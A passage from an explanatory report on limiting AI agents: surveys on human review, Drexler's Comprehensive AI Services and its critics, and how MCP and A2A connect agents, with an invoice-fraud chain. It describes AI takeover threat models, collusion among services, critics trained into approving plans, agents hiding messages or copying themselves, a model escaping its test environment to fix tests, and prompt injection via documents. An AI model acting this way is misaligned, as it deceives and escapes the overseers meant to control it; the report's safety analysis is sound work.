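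Only about 118 of the August respondents worked at such organisations. Even with random sampling, the 56% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. August's respondents were also more senior, with 53% making the final decision on AI purchases, compared with 44% in July. But Plumb reports a larger fall within this senior group, from 88% to 61%, so the change in seniority doesn't explain the overall fall.

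Other results from the same series give more reason for caution. In an earlier wave, which Machine Learning Times republished, two-thirds of respondents were allowing or preparing for unreviewed changes, so the figure seems to have risen before it fell. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools went from 31% to 59% between July and August. Companies rarely adopt software that fast, so it is more likely that the two groups of volunteers differed in ways other than seniority. The share who fully trusted automated testing nearly tripled between June and July, according to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*.

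The July results also show that organisations whose agents had passed internal tests and then failed customers were the most likely to be removing humans from the loop. These organisations may simply have been the most ambitious users, and so had both more failures and more plans to automate. Either way, a bad experience doesn't reliably lead a company to restore human checks.

| Survey | Respondents | What it measured | Result |
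|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, August 2026 | Organisations with revenue above $1 billion | Whether they were scaling agents | 40%, up from 27% in a year |
| VentureBeat, August 2026 | About 118 at organisations with autonomous agents | Whether they allowed some unreviewed changes to live systems, or were preparing to | 56%, down from 75% in a month |
| Pogorelec, November 2026 | 3,600 decision-makers | Whether their AI could act on its own | More than half |

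The November survey is the closest thing to a later measurement, but its question was much broader than VentureBeat's, so it can't show whether the August drop lasted.

The McKinsey and VentureBeat results can both be right, since a company can use many more agents while still requiring a person to approve each consequential change. The VentureBeat series also suggests that companies sometimes reverse their plans to remove human review. But such large monthly changes in small groups of volunteers are weak evidence of a trend in either direction.

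### Whether slow organisations make the limits last

Some researchers expect companies to be slow to relax their limits even if models improve quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the speed at which society is transformed will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI capability. Narayanan and Kapoor had explained why a year earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, organisations adopt them, and their use spreads through the economy. Each stage can only move so fast, so a sudden advance in methods doesn't produce an equally sudden change in the economy. They expected the largest economic effects to take decades, and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs.

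If they are right, the limits on agents could outlast the technical reasons for them. Even with a better model, an insurer that wanted to remove its nurses from the approval process would have to rewrite procedures, satisfy regulators and decide who is liable for mistakes. The technical reasons may also persist. Princeton researchers who measure the reliability of agents found little progress in consistency, and they recommend that companies require a minimum level of consistency before deployment. Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

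But they don't think organisational obstacles are permanent, or always desirable. They call identifying a bottleneck only the "starting point" of analysis. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They ask whether drug testing can be made faster too, perhaps by doing some of it in computer simulations. The same approach to insurance would mean looking for a safe way to approve claims with fewer nurses. On this account, lifting the limits takes time, and people should work to lift the ones that hold back benefits.

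How quickly a limit is relaxed depends on its kind. Removing a legally required signature may take years of negotiation. One person can turn on auto-approval in a moment, and many Claude Code users did so within months. Step caps and tool permissions probably fall in between, since an engineer can change them quickly but may need a manager's consent. The argument that organisations are slow to relax limits applies best to legally required ones, and it is weakest for new companies that design their procedures around agents.

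Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026), however, argue in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* that competition is driving AI into use faster than people can control it. Both arguments can be true, because Kapoor and colleagues are describing society as a whole, while competition acts most strongly on the firms that move first. The typical firm matters most for economic growth, but a takeover might need only a few deployments with broad access. Slow change at most companies would therefore offer less protection than it seems to.

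Slow organisations may also be slow to build safeguards. As the earlier arithmetic showed, a delay lowers the eventual risk only if something improves in the meantime, and Kapoor and colleagues say that slowing change can give people time to shape AI's effects. VentureBeat's August survey gives a small indication of how companies plan to use that time. 30% of respondents expected human review to be the fastest-growing area of their reliability spending over the next year, 26% chose tools for monitoring live systems, and only 11% chose safety and policy evaluation, which includes testing whether an agent refuses when it should.

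## Drexler's proposal for general capability from bounded AI services

Companies would have less reason to loosen the limits on their agents if bounded systems could do everything people might want from a general one. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that they could. At the time, much of the work on catastrophic AI risk was about a single agent that improves itself until it far surpasses humans, and then pursues some open-ended goal. Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, thought many separate AI services could together become just as capable, a proposal called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

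### The premises

An AI service, in Drexler's sense, delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time. His report's main example is a translation system, which receives a text in one language and returns it in another, completing the job. Translating well may require a lot of knowledge about chemistry, history or sport, but this knowledge doesn't give the system any aim beyond translating the text.

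The first premise is that the tasks people want done are bounded like this, or that developers can make them so. Even for a task as large as curing cancer, different specialists propose treatments, design experiments, analyse results, decide which projects to fund and treat patients. Drexler expects AI systems to divide the work in much the same way, because the skills have little in common and a system can learn each one separately.

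The second premise is that AI development is a set of such tasks. If AI can eventually automate any human task, then it can eventually automate AI development. One service might search for better network designs while others assemble training data or test the results. Progress could become very fast, since each improved tool would help build the next. But no system would have to modify itself, and a finished translation system wouldn't need to know how to build AI.

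Together, these premises allow for services that develop new services. When a client brings a task that no existing service covers, the development services build one. The collection as a whole can then take on any task, although no single service can. Drexler regards this open-ended ability to develop new capabilities as general intelligence, and equates the "comprehensive" in CAIS with the "general" in artificial general intelligence.

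Drexler concludes that nobody needs a single agent that pursues its own open-ended goals in the world and contains the means of improving itself. CAIS does include agents, such as one that drives a car to an address its passenger has chosen.

Although Drexler argues that such an agent is unnecessary, he expects people to build one unless someone actively prevents it, because so many want to realise the dream of AGI. CAIS is therefore partly a description of how companies already develop AI and partly a recommendation that they continue.

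### Why bounded services might be safer

Safety researchers have long worried that an agent with almost any ambitious goal would also try to preserve itself, gather resources and become more capable, since doing so helps with most goals. But it helps only if the goal extends far enough into the future. For example, controlling a data centre next year would not help a translation system finish the document it is translating now, however intelligent it is.

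Drexler also argues that strong optimisation makes a system narrower. A race car can't carry a busload of passengers, because its designers removed everything that didn't make it faster. If developers penalise an AI system for using computing power, training should remove abilities its task doesn't require. Well-optimised components would have no spare computing power to plan a takeover. This would limit the system's competence as well as its authority, whereas most companies today limit only authority.

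Other controls work even if nobody understands how a system works internally. Developers can decide what information it receives, how large it is and what it remembers after a job. They can keep each released version fixed, so that people use the same system that was tested. Developers can also monitor which other services it calls. A system that organises food production would normally call services for cooking and delivery, so a request for help synthesising neurotoxins would stand out.

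Finally, clients can have services check one another. These checks could fail if highly capable systems cooperated to deceive the people relying on them. Drexler thinks such collusion is fragile, and lists conditions that make it easier or harder.

| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
| It works even if some refuse | A single refusal exposes it |
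| The systems have similar histories and objectives | They have different histories and conflicting objectives |
| They deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do | Each makes one decision and sees little of what the others do |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack information about their circumstances |

The conditions on the right are often useful for ordinary reasons too. A client gets better answers by comparing several proposals and having independent critics look for mistakes.

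### A design task, step by step

The report sketches how services could share an engineering design task. Suppose a town wants a footbridge. If we add the report's critic services to that sketch, the work might go as follows.

1. A conversational service asks the council about wheelchair access, flood levels, appearance and budget.
2. A second service turns the answers into technical requirements, such as the load the bridge must carry.
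3. Several proposing services each produce a design, using a fixed amount of computing power and no memory of earlier jobs.
4. Testing services simulate each design under crowds, wind and flooding.
5. Critics look for flaws that the tests missed and for misleading claims in the proposals. Their developers have trained them to find real faults, whoever made them.
6. The council receives several designs with their costs, benefits and risks, and chooses one. A separate decision authorises construction.

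A single general agent told to "get the town a bridge" would have to do the same kinds of work, but its designs, tests and reasons for rejecting alternatives might all be hidden inside one system. With separate services, people can inspect what passes between them and replace a faulty critic without rebuilding everything else.

Suppose a design has a hidden flaw, and each critic has an 80% chance of finding it. If the critics' errors are independent, the chance that three critics all miss the flaw is 0.2³, or 0.8%. With five critics it is about 0.03%. So a group of unreliable checkers can be reliable. But if one flaw in ten falls in a blind spot that all the critics share, at least 10% of flaws will get through no matter how many critics the council has.

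If developers reward a proposer whenever the council picks its design, they train it to persuade. Drexler suggests instead optimising for how well a design would work if the council chose it, which removes the incentive to influence the choice. But competition could bring that incentive back, because a supplier with more appealing proposals will win more customers, even if its designs are worse.

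### Safety depends on the arrangement

Drexler expects the collection of services as a whole, and many of the individual services, to reach superintelligent capability. He claims that people can still arrange these services so that none of them has both the reason and the means to take control.

A bad arrangement of the same parts could therefore be dangerous. Drexler says there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services could combine to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. The report gives the example of a learning system with full access to the internet, including other AI services, whose objective is to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts. It could bet on a company's share price falling, then spread false news about the company or crash a power grid.

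A company therefore can't show that its system is safe just by pointing out that each part has a small job. It also has to consider what the parts can pass to each other, what they remember, what their training rewards and which of them can act without approval. Google DeepMind's argument about patchwork AGI also concerns capability that exists only when the parts work together.

### Whether agents will outcompete tools

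An older debate was about tool AI, which gives people information and leaves them to act on it. Google Maps, for instance, suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools for both economic and technical reasons.

The economic argument is that people become the bottleneck. If a human accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. In slower work too, a human check takes up a larger share of the total time as the agent gets faster. Suppose an agent takes 30 minutes to prepare an insurance case and a nurse takes ten minutes to check it. Removing the nurse would cut the total from 40 minutes to 30. If a better agent needs only one minute, removing the nurse would cut the total from 11 minutes to one.

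People may also stop improving on what an AI can do alone. In "advanced chess", where a human and a computer play as a team, the human at first improved the computer's play by choosing among its suggested moves. By around 2007, according to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided the games.

The technical argument is that taking actions helps a system learn and reason. It can choose which examples to study, how long to work on a problem and when to look something up. An agent can also behave like a tool when acting doesn't help, so in principle it should never do worse than a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when not to act.

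Part of this argument doesn't apply to CAIS, because its services can act. An agent can pay invoices up to a fixed budget without anyone approving each payment, and its job is still bounded. Drexler also separates tactical from strategic decisions. In missile defence or high-speed trading, whoever waits for a human may lose. A government or company choosing a long-term strategy usually has time to consider it, and an AI system that could make an excellent decision could instead offer several excellent options. Leaders also have their own reasons to keep their authority.

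The usage evidence supports Gwern's argument about human approval. Experienced Claude Code users often stop approving each action, and several enterprise platforms let agents finish a task without a human. But this evidence doesn't show that companies are giving agents open-ended goals. An insurer may remove the nurse from the approval process to save ten minutes, but it has no similar reason to let the approval agent choose the company's line of business.

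However, an AI given a bounded task may still act outside those bounds. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them more driven, whatever their developers intend. It gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. The task had a clear end, but the model went outside the expected limits to reach it. If harder training makes this more common, companies will need to limit agents' tools and permissions even for tasks that sound harmless.

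### Whether one integrated system will outperform an assembly

Richard Ngo, who discussed the proposal with Drexler at length before its publication, argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that more powerful services are harder to make safe, but weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

In the footbridge example, simple services for calculating loads and drawing plans would be easy to check. But a coordinator would also have to notice that the ground survey is out of date, that a planned road changes the best location, and that nobody has consulted the owner of the far bank. To handle any problem of this kind, it would need a broad understanding of the world. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* warns that if this coordinator pursued goals of its own, it could use all the other services to achieve them.

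Drexler replies that a unified system would have to perform the same functions, and that combining them only hides the complexity. Specialised training can also produce better components. A driving system that learns only on roads will seldom see a child chase a ball into the street, but a separate model of human behaviour could learn from playgrounds how children act around balls. The coordinator could itself consist of bounded services, such as one that matches tasks to suppliers and another that monitors the results.

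Developments since 2019 support Ngo's view of how to train the parts. Developers found that one large model, trained on a very wide range of text, could translate, write programs and answer medical questions, and that its breadth often made it better at particular jobs. But companies still divide up the work when they deploy these models, using fixed workflows, orchestrators and second models that check the first model's output. A modular system can therefore be built from broadly trained models, a combination that neither side made central to the original argument.

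Ngo also expected unified agents to overtake services eventually, because they would have a more efficient internal structure and would pursue their own improvement harder. Services improve only as far as people direct them to, and people are cautious and slow. If Ngo is right, CAIS describes a period before the main danger, and would lower the eventual risk only if people used that time to prepare.

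### Misuse and optimisation across the whole system

Early responses to the proposal, including those of the blogger Scott Alexander and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, discussed two further problems. A collection of services that can do any task can do harmful ones, and the collection might pursue a long-term goal even if no single service does.

Drexler accepts the first point and says that services could help people do harm in ways nobody has yet imagined. CAIS mainly addresses accidents, in which a system takes control against everyone's wishes. On misuse, he replies that defenders can use the same services to detect attacks and strengthen security, and that a world prepared this way could also restrain dangerous agents if someone built them later.

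That reply depends on the defenders having enough time to prepare. Drexler expects comprehensive services to arrive before general agents, because agents would require conceptual breakthroughs and services would not. But someone might build a general agent just by connecting existing services. If so, the dangerous agent could appear almost as soon as the services do, leaving the defenders very little time.

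The second problem arises even with two simple services. Suppose a planning service spends an hour working out how a company could double its profits in five years. An execution service then carries out the next step of any plan it is given. Each has a bounded job, but together they pursue a five-year goal. The plan might include misleading a regulator, and the execution service might reach that step years after the planning service stopped running.

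The defence is that the planner passes its plan to the executor as a document, which a person or an independent critic can read and reject. That is much harder if the plan exists only inside a single agent. But this advantage lasts only as long as someone keeps the review step in place, and a company in a hurry could connect the planner directly to the executor.

Joint training would leave the services without separate objectives, even if they still appeared as separate parts of the system. If a company trained the planner, the critics and the executor together and rewarded them only for profit, a critic that blocked profitable plans would lower the reward. Training would then push the critic towards approving those plans, and might push the planner towards wording that the critic tends to accept. Shah raised a related possibility, that powerful training in a complex enough environment could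 produce a long-term planner directly, and thought Drexler had not dealt with it adequately.

The safety of CAIS therefore depends heavily on how developers train the parts. A critic remains a check if developers reward it for finding faults, regardless of whether the whole project succeeds. But commercial pressure favours rewarding the final result, because that is what customers pay for.

### Box inversion

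Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, has suggested that the problems of a single powerful agent reappear in an ecosystem of services. Kulveit calls this the box inversion hypothesis. In the older picture, people try to keep a dangerous agent in a box to protect the world outside. With CAIS, powerful systems are all around, and people have to protect a space of their own among them.

The table gives some examples of how the correspondence might work.

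| Problem with a single agent | Counterpart in an ecosystem of services |
|---|---|
| The agent persuades its overseers to release it | Services compete for users by telling them what they like to hear |
| A harmful aim develops inside the agent | A harmful pattern develops among services, though nobody designed it |
| The agent seeks resources and resists shutdown | The services that spread are those that attract money and are hard to remove |
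| Nobody can interpret the agent's internal workings | Nobody can follow all the interactions between services |

Drexler had already covered parts of this when he warned about seductive services that harm the people who welcome them. He also said that a whole economy of services would tend to preserve itself, acquire resources and improve its own technology, because developers protect useful software and customers pay for better versions. These tendencies don't require any service to want them, and an economy can expand for centuries without a secret plan against its regulators. Drexler calls the tendencies tropisms, after the way a plant grows towards light, and argues that they are very different from a will.

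The distinction between a single agent and a loose collection of competing services matters for a sudden takeover, because a single agent could direct all its intelligence at one deception and the services couldn't easily do that. It matters less for the gradual handover of decisions that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, because no system has to plan that handover.

But corresponding problems needn't be equally hard. An ecosystem is likely to have many small failures that people can learn from before it has a large one. With a single agent that hides its intentions, the first visible failure might be one people can't recover from. Box inversion is a good reason to doubt that splitting up an agent solves the problem, but it doesn't show that doing so is useless.

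### What language models changed

Drexler returned to the proposal in 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and judged that its general picture still matched how AI was developing. People were mostly using AI as a set of services, and the systems learned during training rather than by acting in the world. Language models could also predict what people would approve of, an ability he had hoped to use as a safeguard in his 2019 report. For example, a service for planning roads could consult such a model before proposing to demolish a school.

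In his 2019 report, Drexler expected specialised services to come from specialised systems, but a single language model could provide many different services. He revised his view, arguing that generality makes specialisation easier because a company can adapt a general model to a role with instructions or some further training.

This weakened several of the original arguments. If one model can contain so many abilities, a general agent is less complicated to build than Drexler had thought. He accepted that language models undercut the complexity argument significantly, though not decisively. General agents now seemed more directly achievable, and likely to appear even though services had reduced their value. The assumption that defenders would have time to prepare is also weaker, because it depends on the same expectations about general agents.

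Language models also make it harder to assume that a component built for one task can't plan to seize power. A translation system of the kind described in 2019 would not have needed such a plan, and training would probably have removed any ability to make one. A language model, however, has learned from many descriptions of scheming people and machines, and Drexler noted that it could readily act out the worst kinds of agent behaviour if prompted. Instructing the model to translate doesn't remove its ability to play other roles.

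On collusion, Drexler pointed out that developers can use training and instructions to make copies of a model differ, and can choose whether to give models memory or let them communicate with each other. But companies add memory and communication because they are useful. Agents can also find ways to communicate that nobody gave them, as OpenAI's agents did before the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

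Drexler later used the term "open agency" for arrangements in which AI systems with different roles propose, assess and carry out plans while people keep the important choices. Compared with the original proposal, this puts less emphasis on having narrow models and more on the roles people give them. By 2023 Drexler expected the main threat to come from careless, malicious or power-seeking people rather than from AI systems acting on their own.

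### How today's enterprise agents compare

The insurance-approval agent looks very much like one of Drexler's services because it works in fixed stages. The way its developers produced those limits is less similar to his proposal.

| Premise of CAIS | Today's enterprise agents |
|---|---|
| Each service has a bounded task | Mostly true, through workflows, permissions and limits on steps |
| Developers optimise each service for its task, which removes other abilities | Mostly false, because companies put a general model in a narrow role |
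| Services keep only the information they need | Varies, since many agents can store notes and read large collections of documents |
| Independent systems propose and criticise | Partly true, since some teams have a second model score the output, but a few AI companies supply most of the models |
| People choose between important options | Often true, but some platforms allow agents to run without approval |
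| Services together cover every task, including making new services | Not yet true of any one company's agents, though the range of tasks is growing |

As the second row shows, most enterprise agents use general models because these are cheap to run, while specialized models are expensive to train. Drexler had expected cost to have the opposite effect and make systems narrower, because developers wouldn't pay for abilities that a task didn't use.

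How long the protection lasts depends on what makes a service narrow. Drexler's services are limited in what they are able to do, like a filter that can only spot fraudulent refund claims, so the hazard could stay low even if companies gave them more freedom to act. Enterprise agents are usually narrow because companies restrict their permissions, which keeps the hazard low only while those permissions stay tight.

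Companies could move closer to CAIS where the danger justifies the expense. They could train a smaller model on a larger one's answers to a single task, a technique called distillation that Drexler lists among the possible controls. They could also use critics from different developers, train them separately from the systems they check, and erase memory between jobs. An insurer has little reason to do all this for routine claims, but the case is much stronger for an agent that manages cloud infrastructure.

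## MCP and A2A, the protocols that connect separately built agents

A collection of bounded services can do what Drexler hoped only if the services can pass work to one another. Until recently, connecting one supplier's agent to another's software often meant paying programmers to write code for that particular pair. Two open protocols, or sets of rules for the form and order of messages, now replace much of this work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A) lets one agent give a task to another. The protocols don't give any agent new permissions, but they make combining services much cheaper.

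Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and Google released A2A in April 2025. Both companies have since handed their protocols to the Linux Foundation, which looks after many open-source projects. MCP joined the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, and A2A joined it in August 2026. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), the Agentic AI Foundation has grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI.

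### How MCP connects an agent to tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose current version dates from 28 July 2026, divides the work among a host, clients and servers (*Architecture*, 2026). The host is the application that runs the agent. For each outside system, the host creates a client, a small component that communicates with exactly one server. The server is a program that gives access to that system, which might be a mailbox, a supplier database or a payment service.

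The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out how an agent uses a server's tools:

1. The client asks the server which tools it offers.
2. The server returns each tool's name, its description and the inputs it accepts. A supplier database might offer "find supplier" and "change supplier details".
3. The host gives this list to the model, and the model outputs a request to use one of the tools with particular inputs.
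4. The client sends the call, and the server checks the inputs and the caller's access before carrying it out.
5. The server returns a result or an error message, and the model uses it to choose the next step.

Each server receives only the information it needs for its job, and it can't look into other servers or read the agent's whole conversation. This protects confidential data. But it also means a payment server can't check whether an account number came from a signed contract or a stranger's email, because only the host has both the number and the information about where it came from.

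A server's owner can add a tool to its list, and every agent whose host accepts the new list can then use that tool without any change to the agent itself. The server can also show callers different lists, depending on their permissions.

Since July, the protocol has no longer kept a session linking one call to the next, so each request carries everything the server needs to process it. If a server has to remember something, such as a half-filled order, it gives the model a reference number to include in later calls. The number can remain valid after the agent's run ends, so an agent with a ten-step limit could leave a job half finished and continue it in a later run if the number is in its notes. The specification advises servers to check the caller's permission on every call, because knowing the number shouldn't be enough to gain access.

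### How A2A lets one agent task another

An agent that accepts requests publishes an agent card, a file that describes what it can do, where to reach it and how callers must prove their identity. The card sits at a standard address on the owner's website, so other companies' agents can find it without prior arrangement.

According to the Agentic AI Foundation's guide, A2A defines three objects besides the card. A message carries text, files or structured data. A task is a unit of work with its own ID, state and history. An artifact is what the task produces, such as a report or an updated spreadsheet.

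*What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?* (Bhagwat, 2026) lists eight task states. A task is first submitted and then working. It may pause because the receiving agent needs more information or a login. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The calling agent can follow these changes while it does other work. A task can last for hours or days, according to VIPS's *A2A Task Handoff*.

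The caller has no access to the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan, so companies can connect their agents without revealing how they built them. But the caller also can't see how the other agent reached its answer, or whether it passed part of the job to a third agent. Drexler wanted services to exchange plans as documents that a person or critic could read. A2A keeps the messages and artifacts readable, but each agent's plan stays private unless its owner chooses to share it.

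The division between the two protocols is becoming less clear. In November 2026, Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) announced that Claude could work with an MCP server much as it works with another agent. *Claude的MCP迎来升级* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes how Claude can hand a server a long job, or even a complete agent run, and do other work until the result is ready. A server can also supply step-by-step guidance on how to use its tools. A tool in the host's list may therefore be running another agent.

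### Three agents and a supplier's bank account

Suppose a company divides its payments work among three agents, so that none of them can redirect a payment alone.

| Agent | What the company lets it do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice reader | Read incoming invoices and pass on the details | Edit supplier records or pay anyone |
| Records agent | Update suppliers' addresses and bank details on request | Read incoming mail or pay anyone |
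| Payments agent | Pay approved invoices to the account on file | Change the account on file |

One day an invoice arrives with a note saying that the supplier has changed banks. The note is false. The invoice matches a genuine order, so it passes the usual check on the amount. The agents then work as follows:

1. The invoice reader opens the invoice through an MCP server for the mailbox and extracts the new bank details.
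2. Over A2A, it gives the records agent a task to update the supplier's account number.
3. The records agent confirms that the request comes from the company's own invoice reader and falls within its job. It changes the record through an MCP server for the supplier database.
4. The payments agent looks up the account on file and pays the invoice.

The money goes to the wrong account, even though each agent stays within its permissions and none has a harmful goal. A misread document could cause the same loss even if no one intended fraud.

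The records agent and the payments agent never exchange a message, but the records agent writes to the supplier database and the payments agent acts on what it finds there. The chain would still work if the company forbade the two agents to contact each other. A map of A2A connections alone would therefore leave out part of the danger.

Companies faced this kind of fraud long before they had AI agents, and they can still guard against it the same way, by having an employee phone the supplier at a number already on file before paying a new account. With MCP, the company could set up the database server to hold any change of bank details until that employee confirms it. This would stop the chain at step 3, and most invoices would go through as quickly as before.

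### What a request can reach

The number of possible connections grows much faster than the number of agents. In a group of ten, each agent could send requests to nine others, which makes 10 × 9 = 90 possible one-way links, and *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1). A request can also pass through several agents, and the number of possible routes grows even faster than the number of links.

| Agents | Possible one-way links | Possible routes through three different agents |
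|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 90 | 720 |
| 50 | 2,450 | 117,600 |

Most companies will need only a small fraction of these links. But two agents used to stay unconnected unless someone paid for custom code to link them, whereas with a shared protocol, a permission setting may be all that keeps them apart.

A security reviewer who lists each agent's own permissions would miss the invoice chain. The authority to assess is everything that a request can bring about:

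reachable authority = the agent's own permissions + whatever other agents will do because of its requests or the data it changes

The reviewer applies the same rule to each of those other agents, and continues until it adds nothing new.

| Where the request starts | Own permissions | Reachable without confirmation of bank changes | Reachable with confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice reader | Read invoices and pass on details | Payment to any account | Payment to accounts an employee has confirmed |
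| Outsider who sends an invoice | None | Payment to any account, if the reader accepts false details | Payment to accounts an employee has confirmed |

The outsider has no permissions in the company's systems but can reach whatever the invoice reader can, so the source of a request matters as well as the agent that delivers it.

The reviewer should count a route as closed only when something more dependable than a model's judgement closes it. A database server that rejects every unconfirmed change does close the route, at least until someone alters the rule. But if the only safeguard is that the records agent's model tends to be suspicious of new bank details, some requests will get through.

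The same reasoning applies to what an AI would need for a takeover, such as computing power. The refunds agent described earlier can't rent a server. Suppose it can ask an IT support agent for help, and the support agent can ask another agent for computing power. The refunds agent can then get computing power unless one of the other two refuses. Narrow deployment can still work here, because the company can put a firm limit on each agent along the route, but it has to set those limits with the whole route in mind.

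Protocols like MCP and A2A give a model more opportunity to act by letting it reach more systems, but they don't make it more competent or give it a reason to seek computing power. They could make a harmful propensity more dangerous if the model's makers had assumed that its narrow role would contain that propensity.

### Identity, permission, consent and records

In MCP, software that makes a call includes its name and version. These details are unverified, and the software company Zuplo warns in its glossary against basing security decisions on them. Servers that need to know who is calling rely on separate login credentials. The July release tightened the rules for these credentials, for example by barring clients from using credentials from one login service with another (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

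An early version of the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* required the receiving side to authenticate every request. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, added signed agent cards. A valid signature shows who issued a card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the agent is reliable.

A2A also doesn't identify the person an agent is working for. The data company Eon found this when it moved three specialist agents in its internal assistant onto A2A. Its account, *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Agentic AI Foundation), reports that the protocol didn't carry the asker's identity or enough information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it. An agent with access to salary records needs the identity of the employee asking, not just that of the agent passing on the question, so that it can withhold the records from employees who aren't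 allowed to see them. Despite these gaps, Eon's engineers would choose A2A again.

Permission checks have a similar gap. Both protocols let the receiving side refuse a caller that lacks permission for an operation, but in the invoice example every caller has the permission it needs. Neither protocol checks the combined effect of a series of permitted operations. Such a check would be hard to build in because the effect depends on what each company's systems do.

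Under the MCP specification, a human "should" always be able to refuse a tool call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement, so an application can follow MCP without ever asking for approval. Some servers have their own checks. According to 凤凰网, the database company Supabase can require confirmation before Claude runs a destructive command. GitHub can make the user type a repository's name before an agent deletes it.

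An A2A task can also pause to ask for more information, but the question goes to the calling agent, which may answer it without involving a person. For purchases, a companion standard called the Agent Payments Protocol can help supply cryptographic evidence that the user consented, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). That evidence would help with disputes over who authorised a purchase, but it would help less with the false invoice, because the company did intend to pay that supplier.

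Neither protocol guarantees a record of a whole chain. The MCP specification recommends that clients log tool use, and MCP messages can include a trace identifier, a code that lets investigators match entries in different systems' logs. The July release began to phase out MCP's own logging feature in favour of general monitoring software. Each A2A task has a history, which covers only that task. To reconstruct the invoice chain, an investigator would need every system to pass on the same identifier and keep its logs, as well as access to all those logs.

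Ordinary security weaknesses add to these gaps. A server may have flaws, and a model may follow instructions hidden in a document it was only supposed to read. The MCP specification requires clients to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

### How standard connections help with oversight

Standard connections can also make agents easier to supervise. Suppose a company wants ten agents to use the same 20 systems. If programmers wrote separate code for each pair, there would be 200 connections to inspect, each with its own way of checking permissions and recording errors. With a common protocol, the company needs one client for each agent and one server for each system, or 30 pieces of software, and its security team can apply the same tests to all of them.

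The July release of MCP made central control simpler by putting the names of the operation and the tool in the header, the outer part of each message. A gateway, a program that all the traffic passes through, can therefore allow, block or count calls without reading their contents. The company could set its gateway to let only the records agent use "change supplier details". A server can also mark inputs, such as a region, for the client to copy into the header, where the gateway can check them.

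Another extension, which the Model Context Protocol blog describes as stable, lets companies grant access to MCP servers through the system that manages employees' logins. An administrator could use it to see which people's agents can reach the payment server, without searching through dozens of applications.

These advantages over custom connections make the limits in narrow deployment easier to enforce. They are less useful against the invoice chain, in which each agent uses only its permitted tools. To catch the mistake, a gateway would need a record that the new account number came from an incoming document, and a tool's name doesn't contain that information. Good logs would still help the company find the mistake, perhaps soon enough to recover the money.

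Companies can also connect agents without supervising the connections. Installing a server is enough to connect an agent to it, but supervision requires someone to set up a gateway, write the rules and respond to warnings. In the EY survey, few leaders reported full monitoring and recovery for most of their agents.

### Agents under one organisation or several

So far, one company has controlled all three agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026) examines what changes when agents belong to different organisations. The report, which the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, divides deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. The table applies the tiers to the invoice example.

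| Tier | Common governance | How invoices might arrive | Who could stop the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | The company's own agent reads them from a mailbox | The company |
| Federated | Several organisations agree on rules for a shared environment | Suppliers' agents submit them through a trading platform | Each organisation for its own agents, and the platform through its rules |
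| Open | No central authority | Any agent that finds the company's agent card can submit one | The company at its own boundary, with help from public standards and identity services |

Under singular governance, the company can read every log, change every permission and switch off all three agents. On the trading platform, it can still refuse a change of bank details, but it can't inspect the supplier's agent or find out why that agent requested the change. Reid and colleagues also expect new failures from conflicting incentives at this tier. For example, a supplier might prefer fast payment to an extra check, while the buyer bears the cost of a wrong transfer.

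In an open environment, an unknown agent might not belong to any organisation the company could hold responsible. The company can protect its own bank account by requiring confirmation, but it can do little about a failure that spreads through many other firms' agents before reaching its own.

Reid and colleagues conclude that each tier moves the available controls further from the organisation that deploys the agent. They say there will be some failures "that no single organisation's controls can reach". The failures they examine include agents coordinating through hidden messages, and groups of agents copying themselves, capturing shared infrastructure or acquiring capabilities that nobody approved. Several of these correspond to the takeover requirements of persistence, access and coordination.

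Zheng and colleagues recommend rating a composed system as a whole, but the tiers also limit where this is practical. It is practical when one company owns every part. When there are several owners, it may be impossible for any assessor to examine the whole system, especially if A2A keeps each agent's tools and plans private. Contracts could require partners to share logs and report changes to their agents, but they can't cover agents whose owners the company has never dealt with.

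Reid and colleagues leave out failures in which people break the rules they have agreed to, so their framework is a better guide to accidents between cooperating organisations than to deliberate misuse.

### How widely companies use MCP and A2A

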